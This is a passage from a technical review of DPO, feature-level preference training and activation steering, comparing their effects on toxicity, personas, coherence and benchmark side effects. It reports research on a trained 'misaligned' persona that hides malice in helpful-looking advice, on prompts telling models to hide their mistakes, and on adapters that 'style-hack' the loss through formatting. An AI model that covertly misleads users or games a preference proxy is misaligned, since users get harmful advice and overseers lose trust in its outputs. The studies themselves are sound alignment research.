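| Strength | Behaviour score, at least | Probability of correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.50 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | −0.05 | 0.78 |
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.72 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.52 |

Going from 0 to 0.5 raises the behaviour score by 0.45 and lowers accuracy by 2 percentage points, while going from 1 to 2 raises the score by about the same amount but lowers accuracy by 21 points.

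The general theorem on helpfulness gives only an upper limit on the probability of a correct answer, so it can show that strong steering must do damage but not that weak steering is safe. The case for a safe range therefore rests on experiments. Wolf and colleagues steered Llama 2 13B away from harmful and racist answers, and steered its chat version towards them. In all four tests, a steering factor of 2.5 was enough to change the sign of the behaviour score, while the probability of correct MMLU answers fell only moderately. The fitted values of $\kappa$ were between 0.5 and 3, but direct estimates from the activations were 0.1 to 0.4, so the theory predicted the shape of the curves better than their steepness.

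The square law need not hold for preference training, where the changes to unrelated answers may not be random.

### Whether DPO moves activations in one direction

In *D-STEER*, Raina, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) claim that DPO works mainly by moving activations along a single direction. They trained Llama-2-7B with DPO ($\beta=1$) on two sets of assistant dialogues. For each held-out prompt, they subtracted the original model's final-layer activation from the trained model's. They used the average difference as their steering vector.

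The individual shifts were nearly parallel to the average, with cosine similarities mostly between 0.92 and 0.96. Raina and colleagues also used singular value decomposition, which finds the main directions in a set of vectors and measures how much each contributes. The second singular value was typically less than a tenth of the first. When they subtracted the average vector from the trained model's activations, it behaved almost like the original model again. Adding a preference direction to the original model's activations improved its preference and toxicity scores up to a moderate strength, but at higher strengths its responses drifted from the prompt.

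This is good evidence of a large shared shift, but it doesn't rule out other changes. At a cosine of 0.94, about 12 per cent of a shift's squared length lies outside the common direction. If the shifts have similar lengths, the singular values imply that the remainder spans at least a dozen other directions. That remainder could contain much of what training changed for particular prompts.

The subtraction test also depends on the cosines more than it seems to. The final-layer activation determines the next token's probabilities, so a vector that nearly restores the original activation must also nearly restore the original probabilities. The test adds information only about later tokens, where a vector averaged over prompts might have failed.

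It is also unclear what the shared direction represents. Llama-2-7B has had no chat training, so any training on dialogues might have moved it towards answering like an assistant, regardless of which responses people preferred. Running SFT on the same dialogues, or DPO with randomly swapped labels, would show how much of the shift depends on the preferences.

The mathematical argument in *D-STEER* covers only single-token answers, and the vector $\mathbf u_w-\mathbf u_l$ is different for each pair of tokens, so the argument does not predict a shared direction. Raina and colleagues plotted the gradient at many points around an activation and found that the arrows all pointed the same way, but the algebra guarantees this for a fixed pair.

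The high $\beta$ limits what we can conclude about overfitting from this result. When $\beta$ is high, a preference pair loses most of its influence at a fairly small margin, so this model probably stayed much closer to its reference than the summarisation models that over-optimised. Raina and colleagues also conclude that DPO teaches a model to behave as if it held certain values without believing in them, but the number of directions in which its activations move is not enough to tell whether this is true.

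### Toxic neurons that training leaves in place

*A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2024) provided earlier evidence that DPO leaves much of the original model intact. Lee and colleagues used DPO to make GPT-2 medium write less toxic text. They looked at neurons in the MLPs, each of which adds a multiple of its own fixed vector to the residual stream. The neurons whose vectors promote toxic words were still there after training, but the model had learned a shift in its activations that avoided triggering them. DPO had bypassed the toxic capability without removing it, and they could undo the effect. They also studied Llama-2-7B in a later version of the paper.

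Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) found in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* that avoiding toxic neurons explains only a small part of DPO's reduction in toxicity. They took four models before DPO and set the 256 most toxic neurons in each to their average activations after DPO. This reproduced between 2.5 and 24 per cent of the reduction. *Ablation is Not Enough to Emulate DPO* (2024) attributes 31.8 per cent of the reduction to deactivating toxic neurons.

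The rest came from small changes across all the MLP neurons. Training hardly changed the neurons' vectors, which had cosine similarities of 0.99 before and after, but it did change their activations. After training, slightly more than half of the neurons contributed less to toxicity, and the others contributed more. When Yang and colleagues copied over the activations of all the neurons that contributed less, toxicity fell more than it did with DPO in two models and slightly less in the other two.

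They also compared DPO with two ways of editing activations. One took a toxicity direction from a classifier of online comments and subtracted it from the final layer. The other changed the activations of 55 per cent of the neurons by 1 per cent, lowering or raising them according to whether their vectors pointed towards toxicity. Each cell gives toxicity, log perplexity and F1. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, and F1 measures how closely its output matches real Wikipedia sentences.

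| Model | No change | DPO | One direction | Many neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 / 3.08 / 0.193 | 0.210 / 3.15 / 0.195 | 0.310 / 3.19 / 0.191 | 0.203 / 3.08 / 0.183 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 / 1.94 / 0.225 | 0.241 / 2.69 / 0.221 | 0.335 / 2.72 / 0.187 | 0.241 / 1.96 / 0.196 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 / 4.61 / 0.231 | 0.245 / 5.15 / 0.228 | 0.260 / 5.52 / 0.228 | 0.216 / 4.56 / 0.210 |
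| Mistral-7B | 0.507 / 1.76 / 0.221 | 0.191 / 2.01 / 0.223 | 0.350 / 2.23 / 0.220 | 0.125 / 1.77 / 0.202 |

DPO reduced toxicity more than the single direction on every model, and raised perplexity less. A stronger vector would have reduced toxicity further but raised perplexity even more. An obvious choice of steering vector therefore performed much worse than DPO. This does not refute Raina and colleagues, because the classifier's direction may differ from DPO's average shift.

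DPO roughly doubled Llama's perplexity, from 7 to 15. The neuron edit matched or beat DPO on toxicity and barely affected perplexity, but its F1 scores were lower on all four models. Yang and colleagues also chose the edit's settings based on how well they performed against DPO, which biases the comparison in the edit's favour.

The neuron results are compatible with a large shared shift, because small changes in thousands of neurons can add up along one main direction in the residual stream. Yang and colleagues suspect that spreading the changes across so many neurons makes safety training fragile, since a small disturbance almost anywhere in the model could bring the toxic behaviour back.

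### Preference training through interpretable features

To see what a preference loss rewards, Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025), in *The Anatomy of Alignment*, trained a small network to steer a language model's activations and left the model itself frozen. They call the method feature steering with reinforcement learning (FSRL). A sparse autoencoder splits the activations at one layer into thousands of features with short descriptions, such as "Dashes and em-dashes in text". The small network, called the adapter, takes each activation as input and outputs how much to strengthen or weaken each feature. Despite "reinforcement learning" in the method's name, the adapter learns from a fixed set of preference pairs.

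Ferrao and colleagues used SimPO to train adapters at layer 12 of two Gemma-2 models, on UltraFeedback preference pairs scored by a reward model. They compared the adapters with models in which SimPO had updated all the weights. The table gives percentages for everything except the loss. The win rates come from AlpacaEval, a test of open-ended answers.

| Model | What training changed | SimPO loss | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | Win rate |
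|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | Nothing | 6.99 | 53.5 | 55.8 | 8.5 |
| 2B | All weights | 2.19 | 4.4 | 61.4 | – |
| 2B | Features | 2.58 | 7.1 | 56.1 | 1.0 |
| 2B | Features except style | 3.90 | 2.0 | 60.1 | 2.9 |
| 9B | Nothing | 6.09 | 75.7 | 61.0 | 34.7 |
| 9B | All weights | 2.74 | 77.8 | 59.4 | – |
| 9B | Features | 2.46 | 0.0 | 62.1 | 0.2 |
| 9B | Features except style | 2.62 | 18.6 | 62.8 | 5.6 |

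The adapters over-optimised severely while the model itself stayed frozen. They lowered the loss by more than half, but the 9B model's win rate fell from 34.7 to 0.2 per cent. When asked for actors who started on Broadway, the 2B model wrote a heavily formatted list with no spaces between most of the words.

On the 2B model, mathematics scores collapsed whether training changed all the weights or only the features, which suggests that the choice of what to train was not the cause. On the 9B model, they collapsed only with the adapter, but the fully trained model was a public checkpoint from SimPO's developers, so the two runs may have differed in other ways too. An earlier 2B adapter, which used a different autoencoder and didn't keep features non-negative, scored 44.1 on GSM8K at nearly the same loss of 2.60, so low loss did not require the collapse in mathematics.

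The same work gives some evidence that one direction is not enough. Ferrao and colleagues tried fixed vectors computed from the average difference between chosen and rejected responses, and the best had a loss of 5.39 on the 2B model. With their settings, a model that gave both responses the same average log-probability per token would have a lower loss, 5.01. However, these vectors were not trained, and a vector trained on the SimPO loss might have done better.

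### Style as a stand-in for quality

To find out what the adapters relied on, Ferrao and colleagues had a language model sort the features by their descriptions. "Style" covered formatting, punctuation, length and tone. "Alignment" covered honesty, ethics, harm and similar concepts. They then switched off the adapter's changes to one group at a time.

| Changes switched off | Loss, 2B | Loss, 9B |
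|---|---|---|
| None | 2.58 | 2.46 |
| Alignment features | 2.63 | 2.67 |
| Style features | 5.12 | 3.21 |
| Both | 5.45 | 4.10 |

Removing the 2B adapter's changes to style features eliminated most of its gain, while removing its changes to alignment features made almost no difference. Per feature, style features mattered about 37 times as much as alignment features on the 2B model and 5 to 6 times as much on the 9B model. The features were sorted imperfectly, but even if every wrongly included feature had no effect, the ratios would still be about 22 and 3.

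The results show that style mattered more than honesty in lowering the loss. Ferrao and colleagues call this "style-hacking", meaning that the adapter learns presentation as a proxy for quality. That claim goes further than the evidence, which doesn't show that style mattered more than everything else people value in an answer. More than half of the features belonged to neither the style group nor the honesty group, and neither group was meant to cover accuracy, relevance or knowledge. UltraFeedback is also a general dataset, so honesty may decide few of its pairs.

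Changing which part of the model is edited may not fix a flawed objective or dataset. If the chosen responses are usually better formatted, any edit that makes the model favour good formatting will lower the loss, whether the edit changes all the weights or a few features at one layer. Length caused a similar problem when DPO was used to train all of a model's weights for summarisation.

This is an inference, because Ferrao and colleagues analysed style in the adapters but not in the fully trained models. The site could also have contributed, since an autoencoder may offer better control over formatting than over accuracy.

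They also trained new adapters that could not change style features (the "except style" rows in the table of results). On the 9B model the loss was almost as low as before, at 2.62, so other features could replace style. The win rate rose only to 5.6 per cent, far below the untrained model's 34.7, so changes to style features explain only part of the damage.

Ferrao and colleagues suspect that the adapters pushed features to extreme values because SimPO has no KL penalty, and found that a lower learning rate barely helped. But the 9B model kept its mathematics score when SimPO trained all the weights, also without a KL penalty. The same weakness in the objective can therefore do much more damage when training adapters than when training all the weights. Training both the adapters and the full weights on pairs with matched formatting would show how much of the reliance on style comes from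 the data.

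## Giving an assistant a persona: preference training or steering

In the toxicity comparison, DPO did better than subtracting a single direction. A persona is a broader change than lower toxicity, since it affects the tone and apparent values of every answer. *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) compares three ways of giving language models eleven personas: a training recipe built around DPO, system prompts (standing instructions placed before the conversation), and activation steering. Training did better than the other two on robustness and coherence. However, the recipe contains much more than DPO, and the steering baseline was only lightly tuned.

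### Eleven personas, two stages of training

For each persona, Maiya and colleagues wrote a constitution of about ten first-person statements. Eight personas mainly concern manner: sarcastic, humorous, remorseful, nonchalant, impulsive, sycophantic, mathematical and poetic. The other three concern values. The "flourishing" assistant puts humanity's interests first, the "loving" one cares for all living beings, and the "misaligned" one hides malice in advice that looks helpful. The researchers trained the chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B on every persona.

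In the DPO stage, a teacher model, GLM 4.5 Air, wrote the chosen responses with the constitution in its system prompt. The model being trained wrote the rejected responses to the same prompts without the constitution. Training used about 6 million tokens per persona, rank-64 LoRA and $\beta=0.1$. The loss also had a per-token KL penalty and a likelihood term on the chosen responses with a weight of 0.1.

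The resulting model produced data for a second stage, which Maiya and colleagues call introspection. It wrote 1,000 answers to each of ten prompts about itself, such as a request for a Wikipedia-style biography, and held 2,000 ten-turn conversations with a copy of itself. One epoch of SFT on these 12,000 transcripts, about 8 million tokens, completed the training.

### Asking the model to drop the act

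Maiya and colleagues tested how firmly each method had set the persona by adding instructions such as "DO NOT ROLE-PLAY. Respond naturally only." to 500 prompts. They used eight such instructions in turn. A classifier trained on ordinary responses from all the methods then predicted which of the eleven personas had produced each answer.

System prompts were the least robust, and the models often went back to sounding like a generic assistant. Steering was much more robust on Llama and Gemma but did poorly on Qwen. Training had the highest average across the three models.

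The test is designed to be difficult for system prompts, because the added instruction directly contradicts them. Wu and colleagues had found the same weakness when users told a model to ignore its system prompt, and their steering vectors also resisted this better. The test counts a model as failing when it does what the user asked. One of the eight instructions is to answer in the style of a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, which a user could reasonably ask of a sarcastic chatbot.

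The classifier measures only how recognisable a persona is. An incoherent answer full of exaggerated sarcasm could still be easy to classify, so Maiya and colleagues tested coherence separately.

The trained personas were harder to recognise outside chat. *Character trained models can struggle to generalise*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reproduced the classifier results on ordinary prompts, with F1 scores of about 0.86 to 0.95. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls when the classifier misses a persona or wrongly reports it.) When the same models wrote emails as agents with tools, the scores fell to between 0.29 and 0.55. Some of that drop may come from the classifier, which was trained only on chat answers.

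*EigenBench* (2025), a benchmark that scores how well models follow a constitution, found no advantage for character training over prompting when nobody was trying to break the persona. On the loving constitution, Llama scored 1426 unmodified, 1573 after character training and 1579 with a prompt.

### Coherence, and how the steering baseline was built

To measure coherence, Maiya and colleagues had a judge model compare pairs of answers to the same 500 prompts, and kept only the verdicts that stayed the same when they swapped the order of the answers. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that the fully trained model won.

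| Trained model against | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 89.2 | 93.4 | 56.5 |
| Steering | 78.4 | 94.4 | 82.1 |
| DPO stage alone | 77.0 | 75.4 | 87.9 |

The judge was GLM 4.5 Air, which had also written the chosen responses. If it prefers text that resembles its own, it would favour the models trained on its answers, which could explain part of their lead over prompting and steering. This bias is less likely to explain the lead over the DPO stage alone, since both of those models had learned from GLM. Win rates also don't show how much worse the losing answers were. A judge might prefer the trained model 80 per cent of the time even if the steered answers are only slightly worse.

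To make the steering vectors, Maiya and colleagues had each model respond many times to the prompt "please talk about anything", with and without the constitution in its system prompt. Each vector was the first principal component of the differences in activations, the direction along which those differences varied most. They added it at every layer in the middle three-quarters of the model, which is about 24 layers in Llama.

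They set the steering strength by hand, at 0.7 for Llama, 4.0 for Qwen and 525 for Gemma. These values probably differ so much because the models' activations differ in scale. But they used one setting per model for all eleven personas, while AxBench chose the best of 14 factors for each concept. They also applied a repetition penalty to steered answers, which makes the model less likely to reuse words and can push it towards odd ones. In their example of a steered sarcastic answer, the model wrote in capitals and strung dozens of words together with hyphens. The steering looks too strong there, and a lower setting for that persona might have fixed it.

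Maiya and colleagues reasonably count the need for hand-tuning as a drawback of steering. Their results are good evidence that a lightly tuned vector does worse than their recipe, but do not show how a well-tuned one would compare.

### General benchmarks

Three of the personas also took five standard benchmarks. The table shows percentages for two of them, TruthfulQA and MMLU.

| Model | Benchmark | Original | Flourishing | Loving | Misaligned |
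|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | TruthfulQA | 45.9 | 42.9 | 45.4 | 34.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU | 67.4 | 64.1 | 65.3 | 53.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | TruthfulQA | 54.7 | 47.9 | 47.4 | 35.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | MMLU | 74.1 | 74.2 | 74.4 | 73.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | TruthfulQA | 43.9 | 44.5 | 46.6 | 35.8 |
| Gemma 3 4B | MMLU | 60.6 | 59.5 | 59.2 | 56.8 |

Maiya and colleagues conclude that only the misaligned persona caused notable losses, and that these may be intentional, since its constitution calls for subtly misleading answers. Most scores support this, but Qwen's TruthfulQA score fell by about 7 points with both benign personas, roughly four times the standard error of the difference. Its score on Winogrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, rose by more than 10 points. Character training is unlikely to have improved reasoning that much, so these tests may partly measure something other than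 ability, such as how well the model handles the test's format.

The prompted and steered models were not tested on these benchmarks, so there is no direct comparison of general ability. Maiya and colleagues cite earlier reports that general ability declines as steering gets stronger, but at low strength, BiPO's persona vectors barely changed MMLU scores.

### Which part of the recipe protects DPO?

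The recipe differs from plain DPO in its KL penalty, its likelihood term, its use of LoRA and its second stage. Any of these might have prevented plain DPO's failures on refusals and summaries.

The worked example of displaced refusals shows how the KL penalty could help. DPO's loss was the same whether the probability of all other responses rose from 0.70 to 0.949 or stayed at 0.70. The KL divergence from the reference is 0.21 in the first case and 0.10 in the second. In the reverse direction, the divergences are 0.52 and 0.20. Either way, the penalty is more than twice as large when the probability goes to responses outside the pair. The likelihood term also favours keeping that probability at 0.70, and here it has the same weight that Razin and colleagues used to stop Llama's refusals from falling.

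These preference pairs may have made displacement unlikely anyway. Refusals collapsed after training on pairs in which both responses were often refusals. Here the two responses were normally easy to tell apart, because the chosen one was in character and the rejected one was in the model's usual style. Plain DPO might therefore have worked without either addition.

Maiya and colleagues ran only one ablation (a test that removes part of a method), comparing the DPO stage alone with the full two-stage method. In one version of the test, the original model wrote the first answer in a conversation, the user asked it to continue, and the trained model wrote the next answer. After the DPO stage, the classifier's F1 scores were 0.79 for Llama, 0.66 for Qwen and 0.84 for Gemma. After both stages, they were 0.95, 0.86 and 0.95.

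The second stage helped, but it is unclear why. It more than doubled the amount of training text. It also added thousands of multi-turn conversations, which may have helped because the test measured a second turn, while every DPO example had only one prompt and one response. Training on a model's own text also has risks. Maiya and colleagues found that the model's answers about itself were much less varied than the conversations, and they included the conversations partly to make model collapse less severe.

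Both versions in the ablation used the KL penalty, the likelihood term and LoRA. No run removed the penalty or the likelihood term, or trained all the weights, so the experiment cannot show which of the three prevented a failure, or whether plain DPO would have failed on this task. Maiya and colleagues also did not measure quality at several points during the DPO stage, which is how Rafailov and colleagues detected over-optimisation.

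Another baseline, SFT on the chosen responses alone, would have shown whether the comparison with rejected responses added anything. Later work has trained characters without DPO. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) uses synthetic documents, SFT and then GRPO. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026), the teacher is the same model as the student, with the constitution in its system prompt.

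Using the same model as teacher also avoids training the student to imitate another model's style. In the recipe of Maiya and colleagues, the chosen and rejected responses differ both in persona and in which model wrote them, so DPO can widen the margin partly by making the student sound like GLM, the teacher. After training on the loving constitution, the average rank correlation between the three models' preferences among about 150 traits rose from 0.44 to 0.87. Maiya and colleagues attribute this convergence to character training, but the shared teacher may account for some of it.

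Nathan Lambert, one of the paper's co-authors, writes in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that fine-tuning outperforms activation steering for character training. He also notes that, as of mid-2026, there was little public research on character training.

### Fifty behaviours at increasing strength

The eleven personas mix tone, values and habits of speech, and steering handles some of these better than others. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours, from double spacing to impersonating Marie Curie. They used DiffMean vectors at layer 15 and tried steering factors from 1 to 20.

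As the factor increased, the target trait became stronger, peaked at a low or moderate setting and then weakened, giving an inverted-U curve. Coherence and relevance fell throughout and approached zero at the largest factors. Xu and colleagues, by contrast, found that preference flattened at high strength. Both results can be right, because Xu and colleagues measured the relative probability of two fixed answers, while Bas and Novak had a judge read the model's output, and a judge can detect little of a persona in incoherent text.

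The table gives average trait scores out of 100 for steering and for prompting the same model.

| Type of behaviour | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviours | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Persona archetypes, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Bas and Novak think that steering can adjust a model's general dispositions but cannot supply the knowledge that a particular identity requires. The averages fit this explanation. But the model scored 89.1 when prompted, so it evidently has that knowledge. The limitation may come from using one fixed vector at one layer, and they did not try other layers.

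Steering nearly halved the quality of the text compared with prompting. Average coherence was 49.3, compared with about 88 for prompting, and average relevance was 44.0, compared with about 80. These averages cover all trials, apparently including steering factors well past the peak, so a developer who chose the best factor for each behaviour should lose less quality. Bas and Novak list fine-tuning among the methods they compared but report no results for it.

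Their test of sample size is relevant to overfitting in the textbook sense. For a vegan persona, a vector from a small set of examples worked best at a low steering factor, while vectors from larger sets still worked at higher factors. Sampling error could explain this. The random error in a mean shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so going from 10 to 100 cuts it to about a third. The steering factor multiplies the remaining error along with the intended direction. The distance between the positive and negative examples did not predict how well a vector worked.

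### Tuned vectors on new tasks

Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) tuned their vectors more carefully in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*. They built one for each of 36 writing preferences in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, and chose the layer and strength that expressed the preference most while keeping average coherence at or above 75 out of 100.

Results varied widely by style. Bullet points, step-by-step structure and formal or informal tone worked well on both models, while rhyme, screenplay format and third-person narration were among the worst. Subbiah and colleagues suggest that steering works best for styles that models already tend towards and that affect the whole text. Rhyme matters mostly at the end of a line, but a constant vector is applied with equal strength to every word.

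The vectors were tuned on short general questions. When they were used for writing summaries and emails, many preferences came through much more weakly, especially in summaries, though tweet style came through more strongly. The two settings used different judges and rating scales, which could account for part of the change. Still, character-trained models showed a similar drop when writing emails as agents, so neither method reliably carries a style over to a new kind of task.

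### What happens when two vectors are combined

A user may want several preferences at once. Subbiah and colleagues tried five ways of combining two vectors. The table shows the coherence of each result and how much average trait expression changed, in points out of 100, compared with using each vector alone.

| Method | Qwen, change in trait | Qwen, coherence | Llama, change in trait | Llama, coherence |
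|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum, after removing overlap | −28.5 | 36.8 | −15.7 | 56.0 |
| Each at its own layer | −26.6 | 40.5 | −18.9 | 47.7 |
| Mean of the tuned vectors | −29.9 | 47.9 | −19.9 | 65.0 |
| Mean of unit-length vectors, layer 16 | −40.1 | 97.0 | −25.7 | 94.5 |
| Mean of unit-length vectors, layer 20 | −20.1 | 75.9 | −22.7 | 87.6 |

Trait expression fell by at least 15 points with every method, apparently for two reasons. In the first two rows, each vector keeps about its full tuned strength. That strength was already the highest that kept the text coherent, so adding a second vector of similar size takes the combined edit past the limit. If the two vectors are perpendicular and equally long, their sum is 41 per cent longer than either.

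Averaging has the opposite problem. Subbiah and colleagues set the strength for unit-length vectors at twice the average length of a steering vector. With two vectors, each trait therefore gets about one average vector length, and with four it gets half that. This helps explain why the text became more coherent as they added vectors while the traits faded. With four vectors, the text from most methods showed no sign of the traits or went against them. Subbiah and colleagues think the strength needs retuning each time the number of vectors changes, so some of the loss may be avoidable.

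Feng et al. (2026), in *PERSONA*, are more optimistic about combining vectors by simple algebra. They report win rates of up to 91 per cent on their own test of changing personalities. Their vectors represent personality traits, which Bas and Novak found the easiest category to steer.

These results matter for the comparison with training because a constitution describes about ten traits that the assistant should have at once. Maiya and colleagues used a single direction rather than adding ten vectors, but that direction still had to represent all ten statements in every context.

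### Steering long answers without losing coherence

Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, report much better results with two larger models, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3.6-27B. They used system prompts to tell the models to hide their mistakes or to dismiss a distressed user, then steered them back towards honesty or compassion.

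Besides adding a fixed vector, they tried two methods that edit only some tokens. A classifier trained on good and bad responses supplies a direction $\hat{\mathbf v}$ and a boundary $m$. Let $\rho=\mathbf h\cdot\hat{\mathbf v}$ be a token's position along that direction. The mirror method makes the edit

$$\mathbf h\leftarrow\mathbf h+2\alpha(m-\rho)\,\hat{\mathbf v}\quad\text{if }\rho<m,$$

and leaves every other token alone. With the boundary at 0 and $\alpha=1$, it moves a token from −3 to 3 and one from −0.1 to 0.1. The target method moves every token below the boundary to the same point on the good side.

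The table shows scores out of 100 for the trait and for coherence on Llama, at the best setting for each method.

| Condition | Honesty | Coherence | Compassion | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good system prompt | 93 | 95 | 81 | 94 |
| Malicious system prompt | 24 | 94 | 25 | 88 |
| Fixed vector | 75 | 89 | 78 | 87 |
| Target method | 77 | 87 | 75 | 91 |
| Mirror method | 62 | 89 | 71 | 95 |

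Herbster and colleagues required the settings they chose to keep at least 90 per cent of the well-prompted model's coherence. The result therefore shows that such settings exist for these traits, not that steering is harmless at every strength. With the fixed vector, coherence fell badly at high steering factors in later layers.

In single answers, the fixed vector did about as well as the selective methods, but it lowered scores on all three tests of general ability. The mirror method preserved those scores best. Over ten turns with a distressed user, answers steered by the fixed vector became less coherent and were the most repetitive. The target method somewhat reduced Llama's general ability when steering for honesty, because many activations on ordinary prompts fell below the boundary and were edited unnecessarily.

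The honesty vector also raised Llama's score on a separate benchmark, MASK, from 53.6 to 81.2 per cent with the target method and to 75.5 per cent with the mirror method. This is better transfer than Subbiah and colleagues found, but it covers only one trait, which Herbster and colleagues chose for its importance to safety.

### Where the studies agree, and what might explain the rest

All of these studies found that steering too strongly damages the text and that the right strength depends on the model. Those that compared several traits also found large differences between the traits.

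Tuning is a better explanation than the selective methods for why Herbster and colleagues kept single answers coherent. The selective methods cannot be the main reason, because the fixed vector in the same study also kept single answers coherent. Subbiah and colleagues used the same Llama model as Bas and Novak but tuned each vector separately, and many of the tuned vectors reached the coherence threshold of 75. Herbster and colleagues searched all 80 layers of their Llama model, while Maiya and colleagues used one hand-picked strength per model and steered most layers at once.

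The task probably matters as well. Herbster and colleagues were counteracting a single instruction to recover behaviour the model had already learned in training. Their results support this reading, because honesty reached 62 to 77 when they also steered the prompt tokens, which contained the malicious instruction, but only 38 to 42 when they steered the response alone. Giving a model a poetic or sarcastic character in every conversation instead moves it away from its usual behaviour.

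Model size could also contribute, since the models that stayed coherent had 27 and 70 billion parameters and the others had 4 to 8 billion. But the task, traits and tuning also differed, so these results cannot isolate the effect of size. Herbster and colleagues attribute weak results in earlier steering work mainly to poor data for finding the steering direction and a poor choice of layer. One way to test that explanation would be to apply their layer search and selective edits to the eleven personas, on the three small models that Maiya and colleagues trained.

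## Side effects of 23 control methods compared

The persona studies mostly judged a method by how strongly the text showed a trait and whether it stayed coherent. A method can do well on both and still make a model worse at arithmetic or easier to talk into harmful answers. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, built an evaluation suite called SteerScope to detect this kind of damage. They applied 23 methods to two Gemma-2 chat models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters. No steering method produced a stronger effect than their main prompting baseline without causing more side effects.

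### Averaging eleven side effects

The task is to work a given concept into a model's answers, which a judge scores from 0 to 2 for concept, relevance and fluency. Both the task and the scoring come from AxBench. For each of 500 concepts, DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote 72 pairs of answers, with the concept in only one answer of each pair.

Relevance and fluency are two of SteerScope's 11 side-effect metrics. The others cover general knowledge, language understanding, mathematics, following precise formatting instructions, truthfulness, two kinds of social bias, the share of harmful requests the model answers, and the share of harmless requests it refuses. SteerScope has four more metrics, for a total of 15: concept expression, transfer to other languages, and two measures of dependence on training data.

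To combine the eleven, Yang and colleagues compared each score with the same model's score at a steering factor of zero:

$$S(\alpha)=\frac1{11}\sum_{j=1}^{11}\frac{x_j(0)-x_j(\alpha)}{s_j}.$$

Here $x_j(\alpha)$ is the score on metric $j$ at factor $\alpha$, and $s_j$ is the width of that metric's scale. The difference has the opposite sign for metrics where a lower score is better. A value of 0.10 means the eleven scores got worse by an average of 10 per cent of their scale widths.

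### Why one strength can mislead

Suppose one method raises concept expression by 0.5 with side effects of 0.03, and another raises it by 1.0 with side effects of 0.08. The first method may have smaller side effects only because it raises concept expression less. The second is better if strengthening the first to a gain of 1.0 raises its side effects to 0.15, but not if it raises them only to 0.05.

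Yang and colleagues therefore plotted side effects against concept expression at a range of strengths, 14 for most steering methods. The two generally rose together, but at low strengths some vectors slightly improved scores on unrelated tests. On the smaller model, reversing the vectors removed the gains in general knowledge or turned them into losses, so the gains depended on the vectors' direction and not just on a small disturbance to the model.

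The way a developer chooses the strength can also hide side effects. AxBench uses the harmonic mean of concept, relevance and fluency, which ignores the other nine side effects. At the strength chosen this way, the strongest steering method, A-PSR, raised concept expression on the larger model by 1.30, with average side effects of 0.12. In a separate test on 50 concepts, its relevance and fluency fell by only 10 and 5 per cent of their scales. If those figures hold for all the concepts, the other nine metrics must have fallen by about 13 per cent on average, so relevance and fluency alone would understate the harm.

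Prompting, LoRA, LoReFT and full fine-tuning each had a single setting, so they appear on the plots as points. This gave the steering methods many more chances to beat prompting. None beat it on both effect and side effects, although several had a stronger effect with worse side effects. To test whether this result depended on weighting the metrics equally, Yang and colleagues drew a million random sets of weights. When they drew the weights uniformly, in more than 99.8 per cent of draws on each model no other method beat prompting on both effect and side effects. When the draws put most of the weight on a few metrics, the figure fell to 89 per cent on the smaller model and 92 per cent on the larger. A developer who cares about only one or two abilities may therefore find a better method than prompting.

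### Is editing activations gentler?

A separate test of transfer to other languages gives the clearest figures for individual methods. Yang and colleagues gave each model the same instructions in English, Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. The table shows the English results for the 2-billion-parameter model. Gains and losses are in points on the 0-to-2 scales. Retention is the average gain in the harmonic mean across the other four languages, as a share of the English gain.

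| Method | What it changes | Concept gain | Relevance loss | Fluency loss | Retention, per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | The prompt | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 100 |
| LoRA, SFT | Weights in four layers | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 92 |
| Full fine-tuning, SFT | All weights | 1.17 | 0.68 | 0.10 | 68 |
| LoReFT, SFT | Activations in four layers | 1.21 | 0.42 | 0.04 | 79 |
| A-PSR | Activations in all layers | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 92 |
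| RePS vector | Activations in one layer | 0.92 | 0.48 | 0.17 | 57 |
| SFT vector | Activations in one layer | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.35 | 57 |
| DiffMean | Activations in one layer | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 46 |

LoRA did better than the RePS vector in every column here, even though a steering vector leaves the weights unchanged and has few adjustable values. LoRA had a stronger effect, and the vector reduced fluency six times as much. DiffMean involves no training that could push a margin too far, yet it reduced fluency nine times as much as LoRA for less than a third of the effect. Editing only activations therefore doesn't ensure small side effects, and neither does avoiding a preference loss.

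The RePS vector's preference loss is unlikely to explain why it did worse than LoRA, because the vector trained with SFT did even worse, with a smaller gain and larger declines. However, the RePS vector trained for 18 epochs and the SFT vector for 3, so the difference between them may not be due to the loss alone.

The gap in fluency loss between the steering vectors and LoRA was wider in other languages than in English. The loss rose from 0.17 to 0.43 for the RePS vector and from 0.26 to 0.58 for DiffMean, but only from 0.03 to 0.06 for LoRA. RePS still expressed the concept almost as strongly as in English, with a gain of 0.89. Low retention for these vectors therefore mostly reflects worse text, which a developer who checked only for the concept would have missed. FLAS, which uses one shared network to edit activations for any concept, expressed the concept less strongly in other languages,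 with its gain falling from 1.06 to 0.47.

The larger model changes some of the rankings.

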